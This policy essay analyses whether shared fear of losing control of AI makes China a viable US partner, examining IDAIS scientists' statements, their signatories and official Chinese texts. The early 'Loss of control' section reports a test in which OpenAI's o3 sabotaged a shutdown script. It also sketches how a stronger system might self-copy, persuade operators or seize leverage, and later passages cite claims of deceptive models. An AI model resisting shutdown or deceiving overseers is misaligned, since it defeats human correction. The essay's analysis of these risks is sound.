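# The argument that shared fear of uncontrollable AI makes China a viable partner on AI risk

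## State the argument as separate claims

The United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each government sees the technology as central to its rivalry with the other. Some Western researchers and policy analysts argue that the two could still cooperate to keep advanced AI under human control. They say that Chinese scientists and officials sincerely fear losing that control, that many Americans do too, and that governments that share this fear have a reason to work together. Other analysts think Beijing talks about safety to get American technology or to slow American companies down.

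The dispute became more important in practice in May 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and their governments agreed to open an official dialogue on AI. What American officials should ask for in that dialogue depends a good deal on whether the argument is sound. People on both sides usually ask whether China "cares about AI safety". The question has no answer in that form, because people in China say different things and "care" can mean anything from signing a letter to halting a project.

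### Loss of control

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts against their intentions. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) describes a May 2025 test that illustrates this on a small scale. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, told several models to let a script switch them off. OpenAI's o3 edited the script and avoided shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. When the testers left out the instruction, o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs.

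The testers contrived that scene, and o3 did no harm. The fear is that a far stronger system would do the same thing outside a test. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), such a system could copy itself across the internet, persuade its operators to leave it on, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. It would have a reason to do so even if it hated no one, because being switched off would get in the way of almost any goal it had.

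Gruetzemacher (2026), who takes his definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, limits "loss of control" to systems that operate outside *anyone's* control. This excludes dangerous models that someone does control, such as one that Chinese officers direct against an American power grid or one that a terrorist uses to design a pathogen. "Catastrophic AI risk" is broader and covers very large harm from AI through either loss of control or misuse like the terrorist's. Apollo Research, another organization that studies the problem, distinguishes degrees of loss of control, from "deviation" to "strict" loss of control.

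### Who speaks on AI in China

"Party-state" means the Chinese Communist Party together with the government bodies it directs. Three of its top leaders, Xi, Premier Li Qiang and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, have spoken publicly about AI risk or AI governance. MIRI's memo *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* collects the quotations. MIRI is a Californian institute that regards superintelligent AI as a mortal danger.

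China's ministries do not all take the same position on restraining AI. The foreign ministry launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. But *The Economist* named the science and technology minister, Yin Hejun, as a leading voice against restraint, according to the Future of Life Institute, a US campaign group. The magazine also named Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental work.

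The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful regulator of the internet and AI, has the main authority over AI products. It oversees TC260, a committee that writes technical standards. In September 2025, TC260 and the national computer emergency centre, CNCERT-CC, published the second edition of an AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) examines this edition closely. A third edition followed in September 2026. The framework is not binding, but it tends to lead to further action. Four months after the first edition, TC260 had drafted a map of the standards needed to carry it out. Experts from universities, laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the 2025 text, so it is decent evidence of what technical advisers think and what the regulator will let them publish, but weaker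 evidence of what Xi would give up.

Three state-backed institutes matter most for testing and research. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, both evaluate models, while the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence brings researchers together. All three belong, with Tsinghua University, to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which China launched in February 2025 as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet, the State Council; and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described an organisation that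 in 2025 had no dedicated staff, budget of its own or Chinese-language website, and that mainly represented China abroad.

Academics like Yao and Xue can shape policy without holding office. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that intellectual leaders inspire and frame Chinese policy, and that companies also keep some freedom from Beijing's bureaucrats. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments similar to those that developers around the world had made in Seoul. DeepSeek did not join a second round in 2025, and according to AI Frontiers, none of the Chinese firms that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

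"Safety" in such pledges may not mean what a foreign reader supposes. Ten of the seventeen companies also contributed to official "AI safety" standards that list 31 risks. China Media Project, a research group that studies Party language, points out that breaches of "core socialist values" come first on the list. China's muted public debate on AI is also hard to interpret, and Wang (2026) attributes it to control rather than consent.

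### Four claims

With so many speakers, the argument has to say who fears what, and what follows. It needs four claims:

1. Leading Chinese experts fear loss of control.
2. The people who decide for the Party-state share that fear.
3. They rank it high enough to bear costs for it, such as a delayed model or foreign inspectors in a data centre.
4. Fear on both sides makes cooperation achievable.

Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, defends the whole argument but has openly expressed doubts. He spent eight days in four Chinese cities in early 2026 and had about thirty conversations on AI. People kept raising safety before he did, which surprised him because friends from the Biden administration had told him to expect indifference. Shortly before the May summit, he told The Wire China that the United States should seek an AI version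 of the nuclear non-proliferation regime. While in China, he had also shared his impression with his book's translator, who agreed that elites were discussing safety but warned him that the Communist Party had little will to do anything except accelerate. If the translator is right, the experts' fear is real but does not make China a viable partner.

Mallaby names a colleague who disagrees with him, Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Joe Biden's National Security Council. McGuire rejects the whole argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He grants that both countries would suffer if a terrorist used AI to build a biological weapon, but he denies that this drives Beijing's choices. He thinks China's leaders worry far more about falling further behind the United States, and would either refuse a robust commitment or break it.

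These two positions conflict less than they seem to. Mallaby reports what experts and business people told him, while McGuire judges how a government ranks its aims, so both could be right. Mallaby's proposed deal also rests mostly on keeping powerful models from criminals and terrorists. Someone can worry about such misuse without worrying about machines that resist shutdown.

Leaders can also share the experts' fear without putting safety ahead of development. The 2025 framework recommends "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations, and Sheehan and Singer say the fears it reflects include AI escaping human control, and therefore the Party's control. But they conclude that China gives development more weight than risk, in both rhetoric and practice. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, had already found that safety was becoming a higher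 priority for Beijing but remained entangled with geopolitical competition. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw signs in a speech by Xi that CnAISDA's members may be influencing the leadership, but thought the government backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a place in global discussions.

Even if Beijing ranked loss of control among its top concerns, it could respond by testing its own models harder and holding some of them back, without signing any agreement. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, recommends something close to this, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country reduces the danger for its own sake, whatever the other does, and they share what they learn. Suspicion can prevent closer cooperation. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, accepts that the most advanced models pose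 genuine risks, but argues that cooperation falters because the language used to describe those risks also serves to justify shutting out a competitor. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports a related belief among some Chinese observers that Washington seeks guardrails when its lead is small and turns to pressure when its lead is large.

The case for claim 4 is still sound at its core. As Rendall and colleagues argue, no state has an interest in its rival losing control of a superintelligent system, and a race shortens the time to make such systems safe. Thomas Greminger argues in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2026) that a shared perception of threat may be enough to bring even strategic rivals into talks. But talks are a modest result, and many people who speak of partnership mean more than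 that.

### Four grades of partnership

A viable partner is a state able and willing to keep a specific agreement on AI risk. Everything hangs on which agreement. Four grades cover most of the proposals, in rising order of what each side has to give up:

1. **Talks.** Officials or experts meet and explain how they see the risks.
2. **Incident warnings.** Each government tells the other about a serious AI incident, for instance a model spreading through networks beyond its operators' reach.
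3. **Shared testing methods.** The two sides exchange ways of finding dangerous abilities in a model, such as designing a pathogen or evading a human operator.
4. **Verified limits on development.** Both accept a ceiling on what they build, and each can check that the other is keeping to it.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted with approval in Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, proposed a similar set of modest steps: official channels, non-binding guidelines and limited sharing of information about incidents. Few people object to these steps. McGuire accepts talks if they are limited to safety and leave export controls on chips alone. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* praises the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington but also insists that negotiators avoid binding commitments. The governments have also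 made the most progress on warnings. US officials announced plans for an incident line in September 2026, although the Washington summit that month ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, list mistrust among the obstacles.

Shared testing is harder, because knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to knowing how to build it. Sheehan calls such exchanges "delicate but doable" and offers the rule of thumb that if a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to have it. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also prefer exchanging technical practice to an arms-control deal.

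The analysts disagree about limits on AI. Mallaby wants both governments to review models before release and to stop the publication of powerful models' weights, the files that let anyone run them. Sheehan thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably unachievable for now, McGuire thinks nobody could verify them, and Dodge and Hochberg expect Beijing to cheat. The sceptics also disagree about China's motives. McGuire describes a government deeply wary of arms control, while Dodge and Hochberg describe one eager for it because it expects only the Americans to obey the rules, so their accounts imply opposite Chinese responses to any American treaty offer.

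China may therefore be a viable partner for warnings but a hopeless one for limits, so viability has to be judged separately for each grade of cooperation. Claim 3 also changes with the grade. A telephone line would require Beijing to give up almost nothing, so a faint fear could be enough. Beijing would need a very strong fear to accept a ceiling on its best models.

### How far a piece of evidence should move a reader

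A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds. For example, a reader might start with even odds (1 to 1, or 50%) that China's leaders fear loss of control. Beijing then orders a company to hold back its best model until the model passes a shutdown test. (The case and all the numbers here are invented.) The reader thinks the chance of such an order is 30% if the leaders have the fear and 10% if they don't. The ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the belief rises from 50% to 75%.

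A speech in which the premier says that AI must stay safe is weak evidence that China's leaders fear uncontrollable AI. A reader might put the probability of such a speech at 90% if the leaders are frightened, and at 75% if they care only about censorship or China's image abroad. The ratio is 1.2, so the speech would raise the reader's belief that the leaders are frightened from 50% to about 55%.

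Each ratio applies to only one claim. When Chinese scientists sign a joint statement on AI risk with foreign colleagues, their signatures may be strong evidence that they are afraid but almost no evidence that two governments can keep an agreement. The most common error in this debate is to treat proof of claim 1 as proof of claim 4. MIRI's memo makes this error easy because it presents thirteen entries as signs of a Chinese "desire to coordinate", mixing statements by Xi and his ministers with four entries that consist only of academics' words or signatures. Brian Tse's *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* argues against the view that China doesn't care at all. He may well be right, but even then most of the argument would still need to be established.

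A hypothetical example shows the size of the mistake. If claim 1 has a probability of 90%, and the next three have probabilities of 70%, 50% and 50%, each assuming the earlier claims hold, the chance that all four are true is just under 16%. Proving claim 1 beyond doubt would raise that only to 17.5%. The chance of cooperation is a separate figure, because cooperation could also come about another way, for example through a common interest in stopping terrorists. Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. Proof that Beijing would never accept inspectors is evidence about verified limits, but not about whether Zeng Yi or Andrew Yao means what he says.

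## Read what the scientists' joint statements say and who signed them

The claim that leading Chinese experts fear loss of control rests mainly on a few joint statements on AI risk that Chinese and foreign scientists signed in a personal capacity. The best known come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that four scientists started in October 2023. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the internet company Baidu, work in China. The other two founders are Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, also a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley.

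By June 2026 the group had met five times and issued a statement each time. The danger the statements describe and the remedies they propose changed a good deal between the first and the fifth, though people tend to cite them as if they were a single text.

### The five IDAIS statements

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The participants warned that AI systems may "escape human control" and that AI may pose an existential risk, meaning a risk to humanity's survival. They asked for audits of developers and for red lines that would force a shutdown if a system crossed them. Russell's research centre, CHAI, published their statement in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

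The founders' own remarks in that announcement differ in tone. Bengio wanted developers to demonstrate safety before they train a model, and Russell said those who cannot do so must not build one. Zhang called for heavy investment in safety research, and Yao for a global effort towards AI's "safe progress". The remarks by Zhang and Yao, the two Chinese founders, were milder than the statement they had just signed, though four press quotations are limited evidence.

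In Beijing, on 10–11 March 2024, the scientists warned of catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes", from both misuse and loss of control. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its own power
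- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines

The lines on self-copying, power and deception deal directly with loss of control. To enforce all five lines, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size or ability. They also wanted an international audit of each country's rules, with access to global markets depending on the result. They asked developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Letting foreign auditors judge Chinese regulation would be a large concession for Beijing, close to the "verified limits" grade of partnership.

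IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting of 5–8 September, again named both loss of human control and malicious use as risks. Its signatories asked states to cooperate on AI safety and keep it separate from their wider competition over AI. They made three proposals. National safety authorities would agree, through an international body, on model registration, incident reports and emergency plans. Developers of the most capable models would have to present a "safety case", a detailed argument that the system is safe, before deploying it. New funds would pay for research into verification, so that states could check developers' claims and perhaps one day each other's.

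Two versions of the Venice text circulate. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's article in the magazine *Noema*, prints one that sets the target for the funds at a third of AI research and development. The copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has "a significant fraction" instead. The one-third target is one of the few figures in any of these statements, so the difference is worth checking before anyone quotes the figure.

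The statement from the scientists' meeting in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025 is the IDAIS statement most plainly about loss of control. The scientists focused on AI systems that deceive people, and said that some existing systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's newsletter *Special Edition* pointed out that earlier statements had mostly placed the danger in the future, and took the change as a sign of greater urgency. (Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement.) The signatories called for mandatory safety evaluations and monitoring, red lines that an international body could help to verify, and research into systems that are safe by design.

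The London statement of 17–19 April 2026 is mainly about terrorists, criminals and lone individuals who use AI for cyberattacks or to make pathogens. The signatories expected people with minimal capacity to gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. Loss of control comes up once, in the final paragraph, among the risks further ahead. The proposed measures are also closer to ordinary security policy: protect hospitals and power grids, build national capacity to test models, share information about threats and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The signatories also want dangerous models tested before release, and delayed if necessary, under a "legal compact". They stress this for open-weight models because nobody can recall them. This would hurt Chinese companies in particular, since the best open-weight models are now Chinese.

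Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the London text in English and Chinese in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), and the two versions differ slightly. In the English version, states should "commit to prevention efforts", while in the official Chinese translation they should commit to working *together* on prevention. The English version ends with trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, and the Chinese with hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These differences look more like loose translation than policy, but they are a reason not to rely heavily on any single word.

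The London text adds little evidence that its signatories fear loss of control, but two rival governments could probably agree on it more easily than on the Shanghai text.

### The Chinese signatories

The organizers' website, IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, lists the names and posts of the people who signed the first four statements. Of the 106 signatures, 43 (41%) came from people based in China. The table lists each Chinese signatory once, under the first meeting where they signed.

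| Meeting | Based in China, of all signatories | Chinese names new to the series |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | 4 of 19 | Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, deans at Tsinghua University; Zeng Yi, Chinese Academy of Sciences; Zhang HongJiang, founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) |
| Beijing, 2024 | 13 of 24 | Fu Ying, former vice foreign minister; Xue Lan, dean at Tsinghua; Huang Tiejun, chairman of BAAI; Wang Zhongyuan, director of BAAI; Yang Yaodong, Peking University; Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu AI; Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance; Tian Tian, chief executive of RealAI; Tian Suning, chairman of AsiaInfo |
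| Venice, 2024 | 11 of 31 | Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI and Tsinghua professor; He Tianxing, Tsinghua; Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao, Shanghai AI Laboratory |
| Shanghai, 2025 | 15 of 32 | Xu Wei, Tsinghua; Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong, Fudan University; Fu Jie, Shanghai AI Laboratory; Wei Kai and Hu Naying, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology; Zhu Yibo, co-founder of StepFun; Brian Tse, Concordia AI |

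Yao and Zhang also signed in London, as Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports.

The 43 signatures come from 25 people. By main post, nine are academics at universities or the Chinese Academy of Sciences, eight work at state-backed institutes, and six lead companies or hold senior posts in them. Fu Ying and Brian Tse fit none of these groups. None of the 25 is listed as a serving government official. Wei Kai and Hu Naying come closest, since their academy is under the industry ministry.

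People from companies provided four of the thirteen Chinese signatures in Beijing, but only three of the 26 at Venice and Shanghai. Nobody from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek signed any of the four statements. Neither did Zhu Songchun, whom *The Economist* named as an opponent of restraint. The entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee met the scientists in Beijing, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but he is not among the signatories.

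A missing signature is hard to interpret. Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped host the 2025 meeting, and he attended but didn't sign. Indifference is an unlikely reason, because that same month his laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe AI risks, with red lines for self-replication and for deception by AI systems.

### Two open letters and a research agenda

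The most famous text on AI risk says very little about China. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published one sentence, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", which went on to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The sentence doesn't say how AI would cause extinction, so a signatory could have been thinking of engineered viruses as easily as of loss of control, and it asks for no particular measure. In October 2024 Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* displayed about 690 names, of which nine had posts in mainland China. That is 1.3%. The nine were:

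- five academics: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua, Zeng Yi, Hengjin Cai of Wuhan University, and Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute
- three company staff: Hongwei Qin, a research director at SenseTime; Hongyi Zhang, a research scientist at ByteDance; and Alvin Wang Graylin, China president of HTC
- Brian Tse

None of them was a serving official, and Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying did not sign. All three later signed more specific warnings, so their absence is weak evidence of what they think.

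In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went much further and called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would stay until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work could be done "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* This call is about control, and it would require a major sacrifice. A researcher in China who signs it is opposing a goal that his own government funds, so his signature should count for more than one under the 2023 sentence. The call's famous Western supporters are no evidence about China, and a Chinese supporter is new evidence only if he hasn't already signed something similar.

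The Singapore Consensus is often listed with these statements, but it has a different purpose. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), from the Singapore Conference on AI, set out to identify and rank areas of technical safety research. The second edition, *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, came out of a meeting in May 2026 and aims to attract enough public and private investment for safety research to keep up with what AI can do. Over 100 people from 13 countries contributed. The Chinese contributors include Xiao Yajun of Huawei, Yuejin Du of Zhejiang University and Pan Xudong, who had signed in Shanghai the year before.

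These contributors agreed on what is worth studying. People can do that out of professional curiosity, or because their employer wants to influence future standards, without being afraid. The Consensus is therefore weaker evidence of fear than the IDAIS statements. It is better evidence about shared testing methods, because a Huawei employee and foreign researchers contributed to one list of technical problems.

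### What a signature is worth

Signing an IDAIS statement commits the signer to nothing. Zhang Peng signed one calling on AI developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, but this didn't oblige Zhipu to spend anything. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies did at least make safety commitments about their own conduct.

The risk of signing in China is harder to judge. The foreign ministry promotes international cooperation on AI governance, and senior officials received the IDAIS scientists in both Beijing and Shanghai, so a professor who signs a general warning probably risks very little and may gain foreign contacts and some standing at home. Asking for international audits of Chinese regulation takes more nerve. Even so, the consequences can't have been very serious. Yao has signed all five statements, and in June 2026 he was still dean of two Tsinghua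 bodies, including its College of Artificial Intelligence.

A signature is weaker evidence of conviction when signing carries little risk. It is still some evidence, because people also sign things they believe when signing is safe, and someone who only wanted foreign contacts could have signed milder statements. Yao's five signatures are good evidence of his own views.

The signatures can be roughly ranked by how much weight they deserve. An academic's signature on the one-sentence 2023 extinction statement deserves the least, because the statement is vague and the signer gives up nothing. The same academic's signature on the Beijing red lines deserves more, since those describe loss of control and propose intrusive remedies. Zhang Peng's signature on the Beijing text deserves still more, because registration and safety tests would apply to his own company. A chief executive's public promise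 not to build certain models would deserve the most, but the IDAIS statements contain no such promise.

### Counting the same people twice

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that fear of losing control of AI is common among China's leading AI experts. He then finds ten joint statements with Chinese signatures and gives each a likelihood ratio of 1.3 (the statements and the ratio are invented). Multiplying the ten ratios together gives 13.8, so his odds rise from even to 13.8 to 1, a probability of about 93%.

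The reader can multiply the ratios like this only if the statements are independent, meaning that knowing who signed the first doesn't help predict who will sign the second. If the same few people signed all ten, the first statement makes the other nine predictable, whether or not those people's colleagues are afraid. Those nine then have ratios close to 1, and the reader should keep his estimate at about 57%.

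The lists of Chinese signatories partly overlap. Six people (Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi, Zhang HongJiang, Fu Ying and Xue Lan) account for 19 of the 43 Chinese signatures on the first four IDAIS statements. Seven of the eleven Chinese signatories at Venice had signed an earlier statement, as had seven of the fifteen at Shanghai. But fourteen of the 25 Chinese signatories signed only once, so the organizers kept finding new people.

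Some of the new signatories are less independent than they look. He Tianxing and Xu Wei both work at two institutes that Yao heads, and Huang Tiejun and Wang Zhongyuan run BAAI, where Zhang HongJiang was founding chairman. Fourteen of the 25 come from Tsinghua, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory or the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. All four belong to CnAISDA, whose leading figures include four of the six most frequent signatories.

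Other documents add fewer new people than their number suggests. Three of the nine mainland names under the extinction sentence also appear on the IDAIS lists. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, lists Tang Jie and Brian Tse under *Individual Signatories*. Ya-Qin Zhang also signed it, and Zeng Yi gave it a supporting quotation. All four had already signed IDAIS statements. MIRI cites CnAISDA's existence as one sign of Chinese goodwill and adds that Xue, Zeng and Yao, who help lead it, have voiced fears about AI. Those three are also already among the statements' signatories.

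For the first four IDAIS statements, a fairer calculation might give the first a likelihood ratio of 1.3 and each later one 1.1, because the later statements add new names and show that the earlier signatories haven't changed their minds. These ratios are also invented. They raise a probability of 50% to 63%, whereas treating the four statements as independent, at 1.3 each, would raise it to 74%.

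Proponents reply that the signatories' seniority matters more than their number. The Carnegie Endowment describes Yao, Xue and Fu Ying as influential experts who already had strong connections in government and abroad. Ya-Qin Zhang says in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that many governments, including China's, have used the IDAIS statements as a reference for their policies. Gardels argues more broadly that only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside have the moral weight to counter the companies and states racing ahead.

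The reply largely works as a defence of claim 1. The claim is about leading experts, so we don't need a survey of Chinese engineers to believe that Yao and Zeng are worried. The reply doesn't solve the problem with counting signatures, because Yao's fifth is still more predictable than his first. Zhang's testimony also calls for some caution, because he co-founded the dialogues and named no Chinese policy that drew on them. Some of the most senior titles are also no longer current, since Fu is a former vice minister and Zhang a former president of Baidu. People who have left such posts can speak more freely than their successors, but they no longer make the decisions, so their seniority supports claim 2 only if those now in office listen to them.

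## Read what Chinese leaders and official documents say

The scientists' fear matters for policy only if the Party-state's decision-makers share it. Their published statements are the most direct evidence available, and there are many of them. But in most official texts, only a sentence or less is about losing control of AI. How much that sentence shows depends on who issued it, what the Chinese wording means and what the surrounding text says.

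### How official texts rank

| Rank | Kind of text | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Party decisions and Xi's own speeches | Third Plenum decision, July 2024; Xi at the Politburo study session, April 2025; Xi at the World AI Conference, 2026 |
| 2 | State Council and ministry documents; remarks by other leaders | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023; Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang at Davos, January 2025 |
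| 3 | National standards and the frameworks that guide them | AI Safety Governance Framework, September 2024; version 2.0, September 2025 |
| 4 | State media and expert commentary | *People's Daily*, *China Daily* |

Some texts are hard to rank by issuer. The foreign ministry published the 2023 Initiative, but Xi introduced it himself, so it counts for more than an ordinary ministry paper. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 came out under the name of a conference.

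A statement from a higher-ranking body carries more weight because more people have to act on it. A plenum, a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee, sets the direction for the whole government, and the talk *AI Policy in China* counts plenum documents among the most authoritative signs of what leaders think. A technical committee, by contrast, can propose an idea that nobody above it has adopted. Xi's own statements on AI are scarce. The newsletter ChinaTalk described a state media report of his remarks in April 2025 as one of "precious few utterances" on the subject.

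The phrase about human control gained the backing of China's leader within about two years, though it became no more precise. In September 2021, an expert committee of the science ministry listed six ethical norms for AI, one of which was to keep it "always under human control". Sheehan, in his 2024 essay, calls that document soft law from a single ministry. In 2023, almost the same words appeared in the Initiative that Xi introduced.

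The most authoritative texts tend to be the least specific. The official English version of the Third Plenum decision has ten words on AI safety, while the frameworks, which rank two levels lower, cover specifics such as emergency switches and training data. Readers need the higher-ranking texts to judge how much the leaders care about AI safety and the lower-ranking ones to guess what they have in mind.

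### What *anquan* can mean

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". In documents about AI, it can refer to the security of the state and the Party's rule, to control over what chatbots say about politics, or to technical safety, meaning that a system does what its operators intend. Only technical safety is close to what Western researchers mean by AI safety, and it includes much more than loss of control.

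Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security" for the same Chinese word, and they don't always choose consistently. One example is in *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, the Party's official guide to the Third Plenum decision, published by Study Press and Party Building Books Publishing Press. In the English version from Interpret: China, a translation project, Question 97 asks about a regulatory system for "AI safety", but the next line quotes the decision as calling for an "AI security regulatory system".

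"Controllable" is similarly ambiguous. In April 2025 Xi called for "autonomously controllable" AI hardware and software, meaning chips and programs that do not depend on foreigners. Later in the same report, he called for AI itself to be safe, reliable and controllable. Sheehan notes that leaders had used that phrase for years, apparently with national security and sovereign control in mind.

The surrounding text is usually a better guide than the dictionary to which danger an official document means. If the proposed remedy is a bank of test questions about Taiwan, the danger is political content. If it is a circuit breaker, which makes sense only for a system that may have to be stopped, the danger is loss of control. Foreign readers argue about the many official sentences that name neither a danger nor a remedy.

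### The 2023 Initiative and the Third Plenum

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is about 900 words long in English, and eight of those words address loss of control. It says developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The same sentence also covers explainable systems and accurate data. The Initiative gives more space to equal rights for all countries to develop AI, and to opposing "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which reads like a complaint about American export controls. Three days after the ministry posted the text, China's ambassador asked the United Nations to circulate it as a General Assembly document, according to the United Nations' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). This was diplomacy aimed at other governments, and a clause about human control would have been useful whether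 or not anyone in Beijing was worried.

The Third Plenum decision is better evidence because its main readers are Chinese officials. According to ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, it is 50 pages long and contains 300 reform measures due by 2029. AI safety gets half a sentence in item 51. The Party promises to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" in the official English text of the CCP Central Committee's *中共中央关于进一步全面深化改革 推进中国式现代化的决定* (2024).

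The clause doesn't specify the danger or the kind of oversight, so Sheehan inferred its meaning from its position. Item 51 is about public security, and the clause follows disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biosafety. Generative AI comes up separately in item 40, among measures for managing the internet. He concluded that the Party had large-scale threats to the public in mind, not chatbot content. That inference is sensible, but it doesn't show that the Party meant loss of control. The first half of the sentence containing the clause is about cybersecurity, so the drafters could have been thinking of hackers.

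Western readers have over-read this passage more clearly than any other. The Diplomat (2024) wrote that the plenum "listed rogue AI among the most serious threats to the country's future". The decision does not mention rogue AI or rank threats. Someone who knows the Western debate sees "safety of artificial intelligence" and assumes it refers to rogue AI. The Economist's *Is Xi an AI doomer?* (2024) over-read the clause less, taking it as a reference to AI's "potential to endanger humans".

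The study guide should settle what the Party meant, and it suggests concerns other than uncontrollable AI. The harms it names are changes in employment, shocks to law and social ethics, invasions of privacy and challenges to the norms of international relations. It also mentions security risks that are hard to predict, which could include loss of control, though it doesn't name it. The Economist quoted an instruction in the guide to "abandon uninhibited growth" that sacrifices safety. The Chinese term, *cufang*, is an ordinary economic word for crude, wasteful growth, and Interpret: China translates it as "extensive growth". So the guide tells officials to grow carefully, which is different from telling them to slow down. The Economist also reported that Xi is said to have edited the guide himself. If he did, the passage on growth deserves more weight, but so does the list of harms, which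 leaves out loss of control.

Sheehan found an opinion piece in *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, that called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for controllable large models. It was the clearest official-sounding statement of the summer, but it ranked lowest.

### Ding, Xi and the Action Plan in 2025

Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's seven top leaders, spoke about AI risk at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 21 January 2025. About half of the official summary, *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025), concerns risk and how China handles it. He compared AI to a car on an expressway, whose driver wouldn't dare to accelerate without working brakes. If countries fell into "a disorderly competition", he said, AI governance would become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that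 nobody deals with. He wanted the United Nations to write the rules.

This warning is about competition getting out of control, not AI getting out of control. Translation blurs the difference. Geopolitechs (2025) uses "uncontrolled competition" where the official version uses "disorderly". China Daily (2025), a state newspaper, attached "uncontrollable risks" to Ding's closing image of Pandora's box, but the official summary does not use those words with the image. Someone reading either source quickly could think that a vice premier had warned of uncontrollable AI.

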